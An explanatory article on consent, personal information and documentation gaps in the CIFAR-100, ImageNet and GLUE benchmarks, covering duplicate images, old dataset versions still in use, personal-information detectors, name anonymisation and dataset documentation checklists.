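People need even fewer pixels to recognise a face than a scene. Torralba and colleagues cite studies in which 16 by 16 pixels were enough to recognise faces reliably. A CIFAR-100 picture has four times as many pixels, so a close-up of a baby or a man may well be recognisable to someone who knows them. A standing figure almost certainly isn't, because the head is about an eighth of a person's height and would be only four pixels tall. The protection a small picture gives therefore depends on how the photographer framed it.

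Software can also match a tiny picture to another version of the same photograph. Barz and Denzler trained a small network to find the closest training picture for each of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test pictures, then checked the pairs by eye. They found duplicates in the training set for 891 test pictures, and another 104 within the test set. Most came from the same camera shot but differed in colour, position or scale. Nobody appears to have used this method to match pictures in the people group to full-size photographs, but it should work. Someone with a large collection of web photographs could shrink them all and look for the one that matches a given "girl", and the page it came from might name her.

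The duplicates also complicate requests for removal. Every class except bowl, bus and forest had at least one, including all five classes of people. If a mother persuaded the makers to delete her son's picture, a second copy with slightly different colours might remain in the dataset.

The pictures' small size reduces the risk of harm, which is probably very low for most of the people in CIFAR-100, but it doesn't mean they agreed to be included. Torralba and colleagues shrank the pictures to save storage and speed up the search, and the parents of the children in them never had the chance to say whether a picture of 1,024 pixels was acceptable. The small size also makes it harder for parents to object, because a parent scrolling through 600 blurry pictures of boys may not recognise their own son.

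### What CIFAR-100's web page tells its users

In March 2026, Krizhevsky's download page for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still described them as labelled subsets of Tiny Images. It had no note that MIT had withdrawn that collection almost six years earlier.

Krizhevsky's page for the dataset lists the classes and file sizes, describes the order of the bytes in each file, and asks users to cite his 2009 report. He concedes that mushrooms do not really belong in the fruit and vegetables group, nor bears among the carnivores. He does not mention consent, personal information, a licence or offensive content. The only sign that the dataset contains people is one line in the list of classes.

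A file near the bottom of the CIFAR-100 web page, contributed by the researcher Sivan Sabato, lists each of the 60,000 pictures with its position in Tiny Images, or a zero if the picture came from somewhere else. An auditor could use it to look up the noun each picture was filed under in Tiny Images and check whether any of the 3,000 pictures of people were filed under an insult. But the auditor would need a copy of Tiny Images, which MIT has asked everyone to stop using. Crawford and Paglen had the same problem when ImageNet's pictures of people went offline.

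The omissions are understandable in a page from a time when few dataset makers recorded such things, but they are harder to excuse now. MIT could reasonably say that 79 million pictures were too many to inspect, but one person could look through the people group in 50 minutes at one second per picture, and a sentence about the withdrawal would take a minute to write.

Other sites that distribute CIFAR-100 have the same gaps. In October 2025, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models, had the placeholder "More Information Needed" under the standard headings for personal information, biases and licensing. The site counted 66,903 downloads in the previous month. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists the licence for CIFAR-100 as "No known license".

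### Why corrected benchmarks are slow to replace old ones

Researchers can compare scores on a benchmark only if everyone uses the same files. Krizhevsky's page therefore gives a checksum for each file so that users can confirm they have an exact copy. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and deleting even one child's picture would change it. Scores from models tested on the new file would not be exactly comparable with older ones.

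Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in CIFAR-100's test set with new pictures and tested six networks on both versions. Error rates rose by 2.73 percentage points on average, because the networks could no longer score by remembering pictures from training. The ranking of the six networks did not change. The new version is a better test, but a developer who uses it will seem to have a worse model than a rival who uses the old one.

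The repair also spread more pictures from Tiny Images. Barz and Denzler took their replacements from that collection, before MIT withdrew it, and released the result as a new dataset, ciFAIR. Another group had drawn a new test set for CIFAR-10 from the same source. MIT's withdrawal ended the official supply of Tiny Images but did not affect these datasets.

### Old ImageNet releases in newer models

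The ImageNet team made a much larger correction in 2021, when it replaced the full collection with a version that lacked most of the categories for people. Luccioni and Crawford checked whether developers had switched by looking up which version of ImageNet-21K was used to pretrain each of 65 models in timm, a large public library of ready-trained vision models. The last column counts the models from 2022 or 2023, after the cleaned version came out.

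| Version used for pretraining | Categories | Models | From 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own copy of the 2011 release | 21,843 | 32 | 4 |
| Official 2011 release | 21,841 | 24 | 9 |
| Microsoft's own copy of the 2011 release | 21,841 | 6 | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, which leaves out small categories | 11,221 | 2 | 0 |
| Official 2021 release, after the removals | 19,167 | 1 | 1 |

Google's copy has two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's copy lists the labels in a different order and still includes the categories that the ImageNet team judged offensive or impossible to picture.

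Only one of the 20 newer models used the cleaned release. Developers usually publish a model in several sizes trained on the same data, and these 20 belong to five families, so counting models overstates how many developers ignored the release. One of the five families had switched, which is still poor for a correction the team had announced on its own website. The survey covers only openly shared models, and Luccioni and Crawford point out that nobody can tell how many commercial systems were trained on the old pictures.

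ImageNet's website no longer offers the 2011 release, but copies circulate on sites such as Academic Torrents, and large companies have their own. Under ImageNet's terms of access, Princeton and Stanford may end a researcher's access at any time, but no clause requires the researcher to delete the files or move to a newer release. Researchers may also share the dataset with colleagues who accept the same terms.

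Most developers who use the old version probably do so because they already have the files and want to compare a new model with earlier ones trained on the same data, not because they want to keep the offensive categories. Luccioni and Crawford doubt that these comparisons are sound, because so many slightly different versions are in use.

Switching to the 2021 release would not remove every picture from the deleted categories. Many ImageNet pictures belong to more than one category, so the 2011 release had about 14.2 million entries but only 12.8 million different pictures. When the team deleted a category, any picture that also belonged to a remaining category stayed in the dataset under that label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 such pictures, from 1,424 of the deleted categories. Some of the surviving labels are harmless, such as "singer" for pictures from "songstress". Others are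 arguably worse than the originals, such as "G-string" for pictures from "cover girl" and "bosom" for pictures from "lover".

The categories that the team kept also include pictures that few people would have agreed to. The "sleeper" category, for example, includes people asleep on trains, in parks and in bed who did not know anyone was photographing them.

### Which ImageNet-1K people download today

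In March 2021 VentureBeat reported that the ImageNet team planned to eliminate the version of ImageNet-1K with visible faces and replace it with a blurred one. In a notice on ImageNet that month, the team described the blurred version but did not announce a replacement. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found the blurred version on the website alongside the older ones.

In June 2026, the original ImageNet was still easier to find than the blurred version. ImageNet's public download page sent visitors to Kaggle for the contest subset and did not mention a blurred version.

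Both the original and the face-blurred versions of ImageNet appear to be available after logging in. In documentation online in August 2026, NVIDIA told developers to create an ImageNet account and download the standard training images from the 2012 contest. In 2025, Hugging Face's page for the blurred version, *Dataset Card for Face-Obfuscated-Imagenet*, directed users to the same ImageNet login. Yang and colleagues also link to their data from a project page. Researchers can therefore get the blurred images, but they have to know to look for them, while the original turns up first.

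Hugging Face also distributes its own copy of ImageNet-1K, with the faces visible. Its *Dataset Card for ImageNet* is more candid than ImageNet's public download page. The card states that the subset contains "images of people without their consent", notes that blurring the faces costs little accuracy, and links to the blurred version. In August 2026 the site showed 142,413 downloads of the unblurred copy over the previous month. Many of these may come from automated programs that repeatedly fetch the same files, so the number of people downloading it is unknown. The unblurred copy is still heavily used despite the warning.

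Luccioni and Crawford recommend that dataset makers retire old versions through a clear procedure, and that sites such as Hugging Face label which version of ImageNet they offer. Labels would help the developers who read them, but changing the default, as the DataComp organisers did, would reach more people. The ImageNet team could do the same by linking its public page to the blurred files and giving the originals only to researchers who explain why they need them. The loss of accuracy would be small, but new scores would no longer be directly comparable with those published since 2012, which is probably the greater obstacle for people who use ImageNet-1K mainly to compare models.

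## GLUE: personal information in a benchmark made of text

Like CIFAR-100, GLUE reuses older collections, but it contains English sentences, so it has no faces to blur. Wang and colleagues supplemented its nine tasks with a small diagnostic set, which developers can use to see which kinds of sentence their programs get wrong.

### Where the sentences come from

The table gives the total number of training, development and test examples for each task. The last column is a judgement based on the type of source, because nobody appears to have counted the personal information in GLUE.

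| Task | Examples | Who wrote or spoke the sentences | Personal or offensive content that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 10,657 | Authors of linguistics books and articles | Very little |
| SST-2: is the film review favourable? | 70,042 | Film reviewers | Names of actors and directors, sometimes with insults |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 5,801 | Journalists | Names of suspects, witnesses and victims |
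| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 795,241 | Quora users | Health, family, work and beliefs; names; insults aimed at groups |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 8,628 | Writers of headlines and of picture and video captions | Names in headlines; descriptions of unnamed people |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 431,992 | Speakers and writers from ten sources, and paid workers | What people said about themselves and those they know |
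| QNLI: does the sentence answer the question? | 115,669 | Wikipedia editors, and paid workers | Life stories, mostly of public figures |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 5,767 | Journalists and Wikipedia editors | As for news and Wikipedia |
| WNLI: whom or what does the pronoun mean? | 852 | Researchers and novelists | Almost none |

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) took CoLA's sentences from published linguistics literature, where authors usually make up examples to illustrate a rule. A sentence such as "Our friends won't buy this analysis" contains no personal information. But CoLA and WNLI together supply less than 1 per cent of GLUE. Quora supplies 55 per cent, so members of the public wrote most of the benchmark without intending their text for a dataset.

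Each record contains only the text, a label and a number. GLUE therefore doesn't show who asked a question or wrote a review, which gives the writers some protection but doesn't protect the people named in the sentences.

### Film critics, Quora users and people in the news

Film critics write for the public, so reusing their sentences raises copyright concerns more than privacy concerns. The people they write about are mostly actors and directors, who expect to be reviewed. Still, a cruel remark about an actor's looks is a clear example of a negative sentence, and it would stay in the dataset even if the critic withdrew the review.

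Quora's users had more reason to expect privacy, at least for some questions. Quora released the question pairs in 2017, and two of its employees gave Wang and colleagues access to unpublished test data. Users had accepted the site's terms when they posted, but there is no sign that anyone asked them about this use. Many questions are harmless, such as one about what life is like for a mathematics student, but people also use such sites to ask about an illness, a debt or a failing marriage. If a woman asked why the only dentist in a named village dismissed her two weeks after she announced her pregnancy, many villagers could identify her even though the question contains no personal name. Searching for a question's exact words might also lead to the original page, much as Prabhu and Birhane traced people in ImageNet with reverse image search.

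In news text, the main concern is the people in the story. Hugging Face's card for GLUE illustrates the MRPC task with a sentence about a named man accusing his brother of distorting his evidence. The man was on trial for the 2002 Bali bombings, so journalists had good reason to report his words. The sentence doesn't name the brother, but anyone who looks up the defendant can identify him. Most people in court reports are far less well known. A newspaper can correct a story after an acquittal, but the sentence in GLUE stays as it was when it was collected.

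### Telephone calls and letters in MNLI

In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman describe how they made MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). They chose ten kinds of speech and writing that together would come close to the full range of modern American English. These include government reports, travel guides, fiction, letters, telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

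The telephone section is the largest of these three. According to *The Lifted Matrix-Space Model for Semantic Composition* (2017), it is a word-for-word transcription. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) lists 83,348 training pairs from telephone calls, more than a fifth of MNLI's training data. Each line normally appears in three pairs, so these come from about 28,000 lines of real conversation.

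The calls come from Switchboard, a collection researchers recorded in 1990 and 1991. The callers were volunteers who knew they were being recorded, so they are among the few people in GLUE who gave any consent. But they agreed to speech research, and could hardly have foreseen a benchmark 27 years later or the many companies that have since trained models on it. They also talked about husbands, children and colleagues, who had not volunteered.

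Face-to-face conversations and letters each supply 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and no training data. The letters are mostly charities' fundraising appeals written for many readers, so they are less private than they sound. The conversations are more personal, because they come from recordings of residents of the Charlotte area in North Carolina, many of whom were telling stories about their own lives.

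### False sentences about real people

The ten sources supply only the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Paid online workers wrote the second, as *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains. These workers knew they were writing for a dataset, so their half of the text raises the fewest questions about consent.

For each line they saw, MNLI's workers had to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was "definitely incorrect". MNLI therefore contains roughly 144,000 sentences that workers wrote to be false. If the original line was about a real person, the false one may be too. The label marks the two sentences as contradictory, but a developer who copies only the second column loses that label.

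Wang and colleagues did something similar for their diagnostic set. They took real sentences from news stories, Wikipedia, academic papers and Reddit, then changed a word or two to alter the meaning. The altered sentences appear in a copy of GLUE that a user uploaded to Hugging Face and that was still online in July 2026. In one pair, a business executive, quoted by name, calls Brexit irreversible, and in the altered version he calls it reversible. Another altered sentence credits Gandhi with a strategy of violent protest. Nobody is likely to be misled about Gandhi, and the executive has probably suffered no harm, but the dataset attributes to him a quotation he never gave.

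### What GLUE's pages tell users

| Page | Date | What users learn | Consent, personal information and offensive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GLUE paper | 2018 | The source of the sentences in every task | No discussion |
| Hugging Face's card | November 2024 | Tasks, sizes, sample records, where to look for licences | Placeholder under "Personal and Sensitive Information" |
| TensorFlow's catalogue | September 2026 | Tasks, sizes, papers to cite | No discussion |

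Wang and colleagues disclose that the benchmark contains news and questions from a public website, so readers can work out that real people appear in it. Benchmark makers can also restrict access when they see a reason to, as Wang and colleagues did to protect the competition. For four of the nine tasks they used test answers that had never been public, and developers must upload their results to the GLUE website for scoring, at most twice a day.

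The card on Hugging Face belongs to the account of the New York University research group behind GLUE. In the November 2024 copy, the sections on personal information, biases, social impact and the people who produced the text have the placeholder "More Information Needed". CIFAR-100's page had the same placeholder. For licensing, the card refers users to the original datasets, so a developer has to look up each one separately, and learns only what the copyright holders allow. TensorFlow's listing of the Hugging Face copy gives the licence as "No known license".

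Hugging Face merged a user's changes to other parts of the card in January 2024. Later that year *Fix metadata in dataset card*, an edit by staff member albertvillanova, added the sentence on licences, links to the GLUE website and a longer list of papers to cite. Both edits left the placeholder for personal information in place, and Hugging Face's file list showed no further change to the card by April 2025. TensorFlow's catalogue describes each task in detail, but almost entirely in the words of the GLUE paper, so it has the same omissions.

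GLUE's makers already know enough to fill most of these gaps. They could state that MRPC and RTE contain the names of people in news reports, that Quora users did not individually agree to the release, and that some sentences about named people are deliberately false.

### Why nobody can blur a name

Blurring faces reduced the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers only slightly, because it usually leaves the rest of the photograph intact. Removing a name from GLUE can affect the task itself, because the name is part of a sentence whose meaning the benchmark tests.

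Faces also look roughly alike, while personal information in text takes many forms. Software finds some of it by pattern, such as an email address, which has an @ sign in the middle, or an American Social Security number, which has nine digits in three groups. Names follow no such pattern, so a program has to recognise them from lists and from the words around them.

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, measured how often both methods go wrong. They searched C4, a collection of about 365 million web pages for training language models, with Presidio, the Microsoft tool that Hong and colleagues later used on image captions, and with simple patterns of their own. For each method, they then checked by hand a random sample of 200 detections of each type of personal information. They did the checking themselves because hiring outside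 workers would have exposed the information to more people.

| Type | Presidio detections that were right | Pattern detections that were right | Presidio's total in C4 | Likely true number in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.0% | 74.5% | 9.1 million | 9 million |
| International bank account number | 98.5% | 7.5% | 4,777 | 4,700 |
| Phone number | 95.5% | 67.5% | 19.6 million | 19 million |
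| Name | 52.0% | not tested | 1.44 billion | 750 million |
| Internet address of a device | 26.0% | 38.5% | 1.9 million | 490,000 |
| Credit card number | 2.5% | 0.5% | 61,405 | 1,500 |
| American bank account number | 0.5% | not tested | 7.1 million | 36,000 |
| American Social Security number | 0% | 0% | 2.4 million | unknown |

The last column is Presidio's total multiplied by its share of correct detections. The estimates for card and bank numbers are very rough because they depend on five correct detections and one, respectively.

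International bank account numbers are an example of why the two methods differ so much. They contain two check digits, which a program can verify with a short calculation. The researchers' simple pattern skipped this calculation and matched 11 times as many strings as Presidio, including book numbers and article codes. American bank account numbers are just 8 to 17 digits long, as are many other numbers. Presidio also made cruder mistakes, often labelling a single colon as a device's internet address.

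Names matter most for GLUE, but nearly half of what Presidio flagged as names was ordinary words, which a curator would lose by deleting everything it flagged. Subramani and colleagues could not measure how many real names it missed, because that would have required marking every name in a large sample of pages. A current language model would probably do better, since it can use the whole passage to decide whether "Grace" is a person, but it would cost much more to run on hundreds of millions of pages.

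### One sentence with the names removed

Even with a perfect detector, the curator would still have to decide what to put in place of a name. In an invented pair like those in RTE, the first sentence is "Dana Whitlock told police that her neighbour, Peter Osei, had stolen her car," and the second is "Peter Osei accused Dana Whitlock of theft." A program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. It does not, because Whitlock accused Osei.

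| Treatment | First sentence | Second sentence | Does the second follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dana Whitlock told police that her neighbour, Peter Osei, had stolen her car. | Peter Osei accused Dana Whitlock of theft. | No |
| Deletion | Told police that her neighbour had stolen her car. | Accused of theft. | Impossible to tell |
| Placeholder | NAME told police that her neighbour, NAME, had stolen her car. | NAME accused NAME of theft. | It seems to |
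| Substitute names | Laura Finch told police that her neighbour, Mark Doyle, had stolen her car. | Mark Doyle accused Laura Finch of theft. | No |

Deletion makes the example unusable. The placeholder is worse in one respect, because the pair still looks usable but the stored answer seems wrong, and a model trained on it would learn a mistake. Subramani and colleagues recommend placeholders of this kind as a fail-safe, which makes sense for the web pages they studied, because training a language model on them requires only readable text. For GLUE, a curator would need a separate placeholder for each person, such as PERSON-A and PERSON-B, and software that can match "Mr Osei" and "Peter" to the same man.

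Substitute names preserve the answer if the software replaces every mention consistently and chooses a woman's name to fit "her". But there is probably a real Mark Doyle with a neighbour called Laura, and the dataset now contains an accusation of theft against him. Readers may not know that the names are false unless the curator tells them.

None of the three treatments hides the police report, the car or the quarrel between neighbours. If the sentence also gave a street and a date, local people would know who was involved. Subramani and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that gender, date of birth and postcode together are enough to identify 87 per cent of people in the United States.

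Removing the names of public figures often protects nobody and makes the test examples invalid. One category of GLUE's diagnostic set covers different expressions for the same person, and Wang and colleagues give "Theresa May" and "the British Prime Minister" as an example. If an invented name replaced hers, the two expressions would no longer refer to the same person. Exempting public figures would keep such examples, but somebody would have to decide who counts as one. A president clearly does, but a witness who appeared in the newspapers for a week in 2003 is much harder to classify.

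### Four levels of risk

A curator who can't remove all the personal information from a dataset needs to know what to remove first. Subramani and colleagues propose sorting it into four levels, based on how many people each piece of information applies to and whether it is sensitive. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fits a large group and picks out no individual or small group | "She is Portuguese" |
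| Medium | Fits a small group and reveals nothing sensitive | "He sings in the village choir" |
| High | Identifies one person, or fits a small group and reveals something sensitive | A personal email address, or "one of the choir's two tenors has HIV" |
| Extreme | Identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them | A full name next to a diagnosis |

The levels are useful because they separate how identifying a detail is from how much harm it could do. They also show why the detector results are discouraging, since card and bank numbers can lead directly to theft and Presidio was almost always wrong about the card numbers and American bank accounts it reported.

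Under this scheme, the invented sentence about Peter Osei is at the extreme level because it names him and accuses him of a crime. A front-page report of a president's illness would be at that level too. The definitions don't depend on whether the information is already widely known or whether the person chose to publish it, so a curator who followed them strictly would remove much of GLUE's news text along with the private details.

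A detail can also move up a level because of the information near it. Subramani and colleagues looked for different types of personal information within 200 characters of each other. In C4, almost 2.5 per cent of all detections, or about 37 million, had another type nearby, often a name beside some other identifier. The detector's errors affect this count as well. In the Pile, a mixed collection of books, research papers, subtitles and web text, the share was nearly 3.4 per cent.

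### Personal information in the text that trains language models

GLUE has about 1.4 million examples, most of them one or two sentences long. Developers train language models on much larger collections, such as C4 and the Pile, which contain hundreds of billions of words and word fragments. Any given person is much more likely to appear in one of these collections than in GLUE.

About 98 per cent of the C4 pages in which the software detected personal information had six detections or fewer, but a few had thousands. Subramani and colleagues read the 100 pages with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names, 8 were American voter lists with names, addresses and voter numbers, 5 were family trees, and 5 were logs of bank transactions that showed an account number but no name. Many of the rest were lists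 of harmless numbers, such as book codes, that the software had misread. Every Social Security number detected in the team's random sample had been a false alarm, but a sample of 200 can easily miss rare items, and the team also came across a web page listing the Social Security numbers of dead people.

C4's filters had already removed pages that contained obscene words or had fewer than five sentences, but these rules do nothing to exclude a voter list.

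A language model can reproduce some of this text. It is trained to predict what comes next, and it may learn a passage that appears many times, or is unusual enough, so well that it can continue it word for word. Researchers test for this by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it supplies the rest. Earlier studies cited by Subramani and colleagues used this method to recover email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses from trained models, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These experiments prove that models can reveal personal information, but they do not measure how likely a model is to give out a particular person's address.

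Outsiders find this hard to check because the test works best with passages from the training data. A person who wants to know whether a company's model has memorised their address may need data that the company does not publish. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues found no systematic method for checking and called for one.

GLUE itself carries less of this risk. A model trained only on GLUE's tasks outputs an answer such as "same meaning" or "different meaning", so it can't reproduce its training sentences. But a 2021 study of C4, a much larger collection of web pages, found text from language benchmarks in it, and a model trained to generate text from those pages could reproduce some of that text.

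## What a dataset's web page should disclose

The makers of GLUE and CIFAR-100 could fill most of the gaps on their pages from what they already know. When they released the datasets, there was no agreed list of what to disclose about the people in the data. Researchers, hosting sites and conferences have since produced several lists, only some of which cover consent.

### Datasheets for Datasets

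Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset makers do the same. The questions they proposed range from why the dataset was made to how it will be maintained, and many concern people.

| Stage | What the makers should describe |
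|---|---|
| Contents | Whether anyone could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other data; whether it reveals sensitive facts such as health, religion or criminal history; whether any of it might offend or upset a viewer |
| Collection | Whether the data came from the people themselves or from a third party such as a website; whether the makers notified them; whether they consented; whether they can withdraw; whether anyone studied the possible effects on them |
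| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset and how to contact them; whether there is a list of errors; any limit on how long the data may be kept; how users will learn that a version is obsolete |

Gebru and colleagues worded the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" to discourage a plain yes or no. Dataset makers who obtained consent, for example, should reproduce the exact words that people agreed to. An early draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate section. Product teams at two large American technology companies tended to avoid that section when they tried the questions, so the researchers spread its questions across the other sections. After advice from lawyers, the researchers also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about the relevant facts.

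Dataset makers are supposed to read a datasheet's questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans. A datasheet written years later can't affect those plans, so one for CIFAR-100 could only record what happened in 2009.

Published answers to the consent question vary a great deal. *ConfLab* (2022), a recording of people mingling at a conference event, reports that every participant signed a consent form, reproduces the form, and states that participants had three months to withdraw. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for programs that write code, was collected without notifying the people whose work it contains or asking for their consent. It cites the permissive licences on the material instead, and explains how to request removal. A licence is a better substitute for consent here than in the wedding example, because programmers often license their own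 code, but agreeing to reuse is not the same as agreeing to a particular use. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which covers the large text collection that Subramani and colleagues searched, states that consent "varies by dataset" and refers to another paper. A survey that counted only whether the question had been answered would score all three the same.

### Hugging Face's card and the Croissant format

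Hugging Face gives dataset makers a template for the card that appears on a dataset's page. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) describes the template's five sections and 17 subsections. One subsection, "Personal and Sensitive Information", is for stating whether the dataset contains sensitive data, such as data that reveals people's ethnic origins, finances or health. No subsection is about consent, so a maker can complete the card without mentioning it.

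Cards are ordinary text, which software cannot easily search or compare. Croissant, a format developed by a working group of the industry consortium MLCommons, puts the same kind of information into a file with fixed fields. A program can read the file to find a dataset's licence, check that its files are complete and load them without special code. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets now have such files, on sites including Hugging Face and Kaggle.

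*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists the 30 fields of Croissant 1.1, the current version. Ten are basic, such as name and licence, and 20 fall under responsible AI. Six of those 20 concern data labelling, including who the labellers were. One is for personal and sensitive information, and none is for consent. A dataset maker who wants to mention consent has to put it in a general field, such as the description of how the data was collected.

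Hosting sites create much of a Croissant file automatically by reading column names and file sizes from the data, but software can't determine from the data whether anyone agreed to be in a photograph. Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that writes Croissant files from a folder of data, and it includes responsible-AI information only if the user supplies it. Users therefore learn little about the people in the data from a "Croissant" label on a page. The Hugging Face page for Wang and colleagues' GLUE has the label, although the dataset card's section on personal information held only a placeholder.

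More templates may follow. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) refers to a standard proposed in September 2025 that has its own dataset template.

### The NeurIPS checklist, then and now

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist in 2021 that authors must attach to their papers. In two questions about people in the data, authors had to say whether they had discussed "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose data you're using" and whether that data contained "personally identifiable information or offensive content". Both questions applied to authors who used someone else's dataset, for example by training a model on ImageNet, as well as to those who made one.

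The current NeurIPS checklist, as it appeared online in April 2026, has 16 questions, and neither of those two is among them. Consent appears only in the guidance to question 13, under which authors who release something new, such as a dataset or a model, should discuss consent from "people whose asset is used". An asset here means data, code or a model, so the phrase fits a photographer better than the person in the photograph. Personal information has no question of its own, and the closest thing to the old question on offensive content is a line under question 11, which tells authors who release scraped data to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images.

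Authors who reuse a dataset now answer question 12, which covers citation, version, licence and terms of use. This change means they must consider the rights of the dataset's makers, but no longer the people in the data. Questions 14 and 15 protect people who take part in research, such as paid labellers, but many ethics boards do not regard people in scraped photographs as participants.

NeurIPS now requires anyone who submits a new dataset in 2026 to include a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields, but this rule does not cover work on existing public datasets (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS gives the 2009 ImageNet paper as an example of work that would suit its datasets track. If Deng and colleagues submitted ImageNet today, they would have to describe its personal information, but researchers who still train on it do not have to.

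Other parts of the field kept the older approach for longer. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, still included both questions in its 2024 guidelines. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for language research, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version.

NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without review. However, its 2026 guidance tells reviewers that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward openness about limitations. This encourages honesty, but it also means that nobody has to find out the answer to a question about the dataset.

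### How often makers disclose anything about people

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025, first published in 2023) covers the pages from which users download 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle and two older sites, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Of the 38 pages for datasets about people, two had information on consent and one described how sensitive the data was. Across all 100, three pages mentioned possible offensive content or bias, 30 gave a way to contact the owner, and none listed errors or explained what happens to old versions.

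The sample of 38 is small, but the result is close to that of Scheuerman and colleagues, who found two mentions of consent in 125 image datasets. Rondina and colleagues also found that every page on OpenML and UCI gave a licence or terms of use, compared with 48 per cent on Hugging Face. They conclude that sites can prompt makers to document their data by including the relevant fields on their pages.

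Larger surveys cover only Hugging Face. Yang, Liang and Zou found that 30.9 per cent of the 24,065 datasets there in March 2023 had a card with any text in it. Those datasets received 95 per cent of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent had something in all five sections of the card, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. This measure is generous, because a section counts even if some of its subheadings are empty. The section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text in the cards of those 100 datasets.

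*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 321 cards. Only 17 per cent had full or partial content in the section that includes personal information, and 9 per cent in the section on social impact and bias.

More recent counts suggest that gaps remain common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 34.7 per cent of 3,338 datasets on Hugging Face lacked a README, the file that holds the card. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only 10.2 per cent of 554,300 datasets there had a label for the language of the data, which is far easier to supply than an account of consent.

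In the newest measurement, from October 2026, Arda and colleagues examined the papers that describe 602 datasets, most of them popular on Hugging Face. An AI model extracted the information for each Croissant field. At least three people then checked each field for 102 of the papers, but nobody checked the other 500.

| Field | Papers with the information, checked by people (102) | Papers with the information, read by AI only (500) |
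|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Who the labellers were | 43% | 30% |
| Personal and sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |

The figures for personal information are higher than those of Rondina and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Papers are longer than web pages, and an entry in this field may be a statement that the data contains nothing personal. Some datasets also hold computer code or robot movements, where makers may see no reason to mention people. The figure for licences is probably low because makers tend to put them on the download page instead. Even allowing for this, makers almost always discuss a dataset's uses but discuss the people in it less than a third of the time.

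How the makers got the data explains part of the gap. For *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. They counted consent as covered if the makers mentioned any one of nine points about it. Makers who had recorded people themselves or recruited them online were more likely to mention ethical matters. Privacy and consent were "conspicuously absent" for datasets scraped from the web or derived from earlier collections. ImageNet is a scraped dataset, and CIFAR-100 and GLUE are derived ones. Makers who ask for consent have a reason to write about it, so when a page doesn't mention consent, it is probably often because nobody asked for it.

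### Two questions about ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GLUE

Suppose a doctoral student trains an image classifier on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, tests a language model on GLUE, and wants to answer the two 2021 questions using only official pages. The student would read the ImageNet team's 2021 notice, Krizhevsky's download page for CIFAR-100, and the Hugging Face card kept by the GLUE makers' research group.

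| Dataset | Consent | Personally identifiable information | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | No information | Yes. ImageNet's team writes that many people appear incidentally and that their privacy "is a concern", and describes a version with blurred faces | Unclear. The team removed 2,702 categories of people from the full collection because they might cause "problematic behaviors" in models, but left the 1,000 categories of this subset as they were |
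| CIFAR-100 | No information | Only by inference. Krizhevsky lists five classes of people | No information |
| GLUE | No information | Only by inference, from a sample sentence that names a man on trial | No information |

The official pages do not cover consent, so that is all the student can write about it. Only ImageNet's notice gives a direct answer on personal information, and that answer is incomplete. The team does not mention the pornographic and voyeuristic pictures that Prabhu and Birhane found in the same 1,000 categories, or the addresses and licence plates that remain readable after face blurring.

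The student could still tick "yes" for both questions, because NeurIPS asked whether authors had discussed consent, and stating that it is unknown counts as discussion. Two other sources give better answers. The card for Hugging Face's copy of ImageNet states plainly that the dataset includes people who did not consent, and the GLUE paper names the sources of the sentences. But a student who trusted the official pages would miss the card's statement, which is the most direct one on consent for any of the three datasets.

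Under the current checklist, the student would have less to do but would still get stuck on licences. ImageNet has terms of access. For CIFAR-100, Krizhevsky asks for a citation and gives no licence. Hugging Face lists GLUE's licence as "other", so the student would have to check the nine original datasets. NeurIPS gives "we were unable to find the license" as an example of a proper reason for answering "no".

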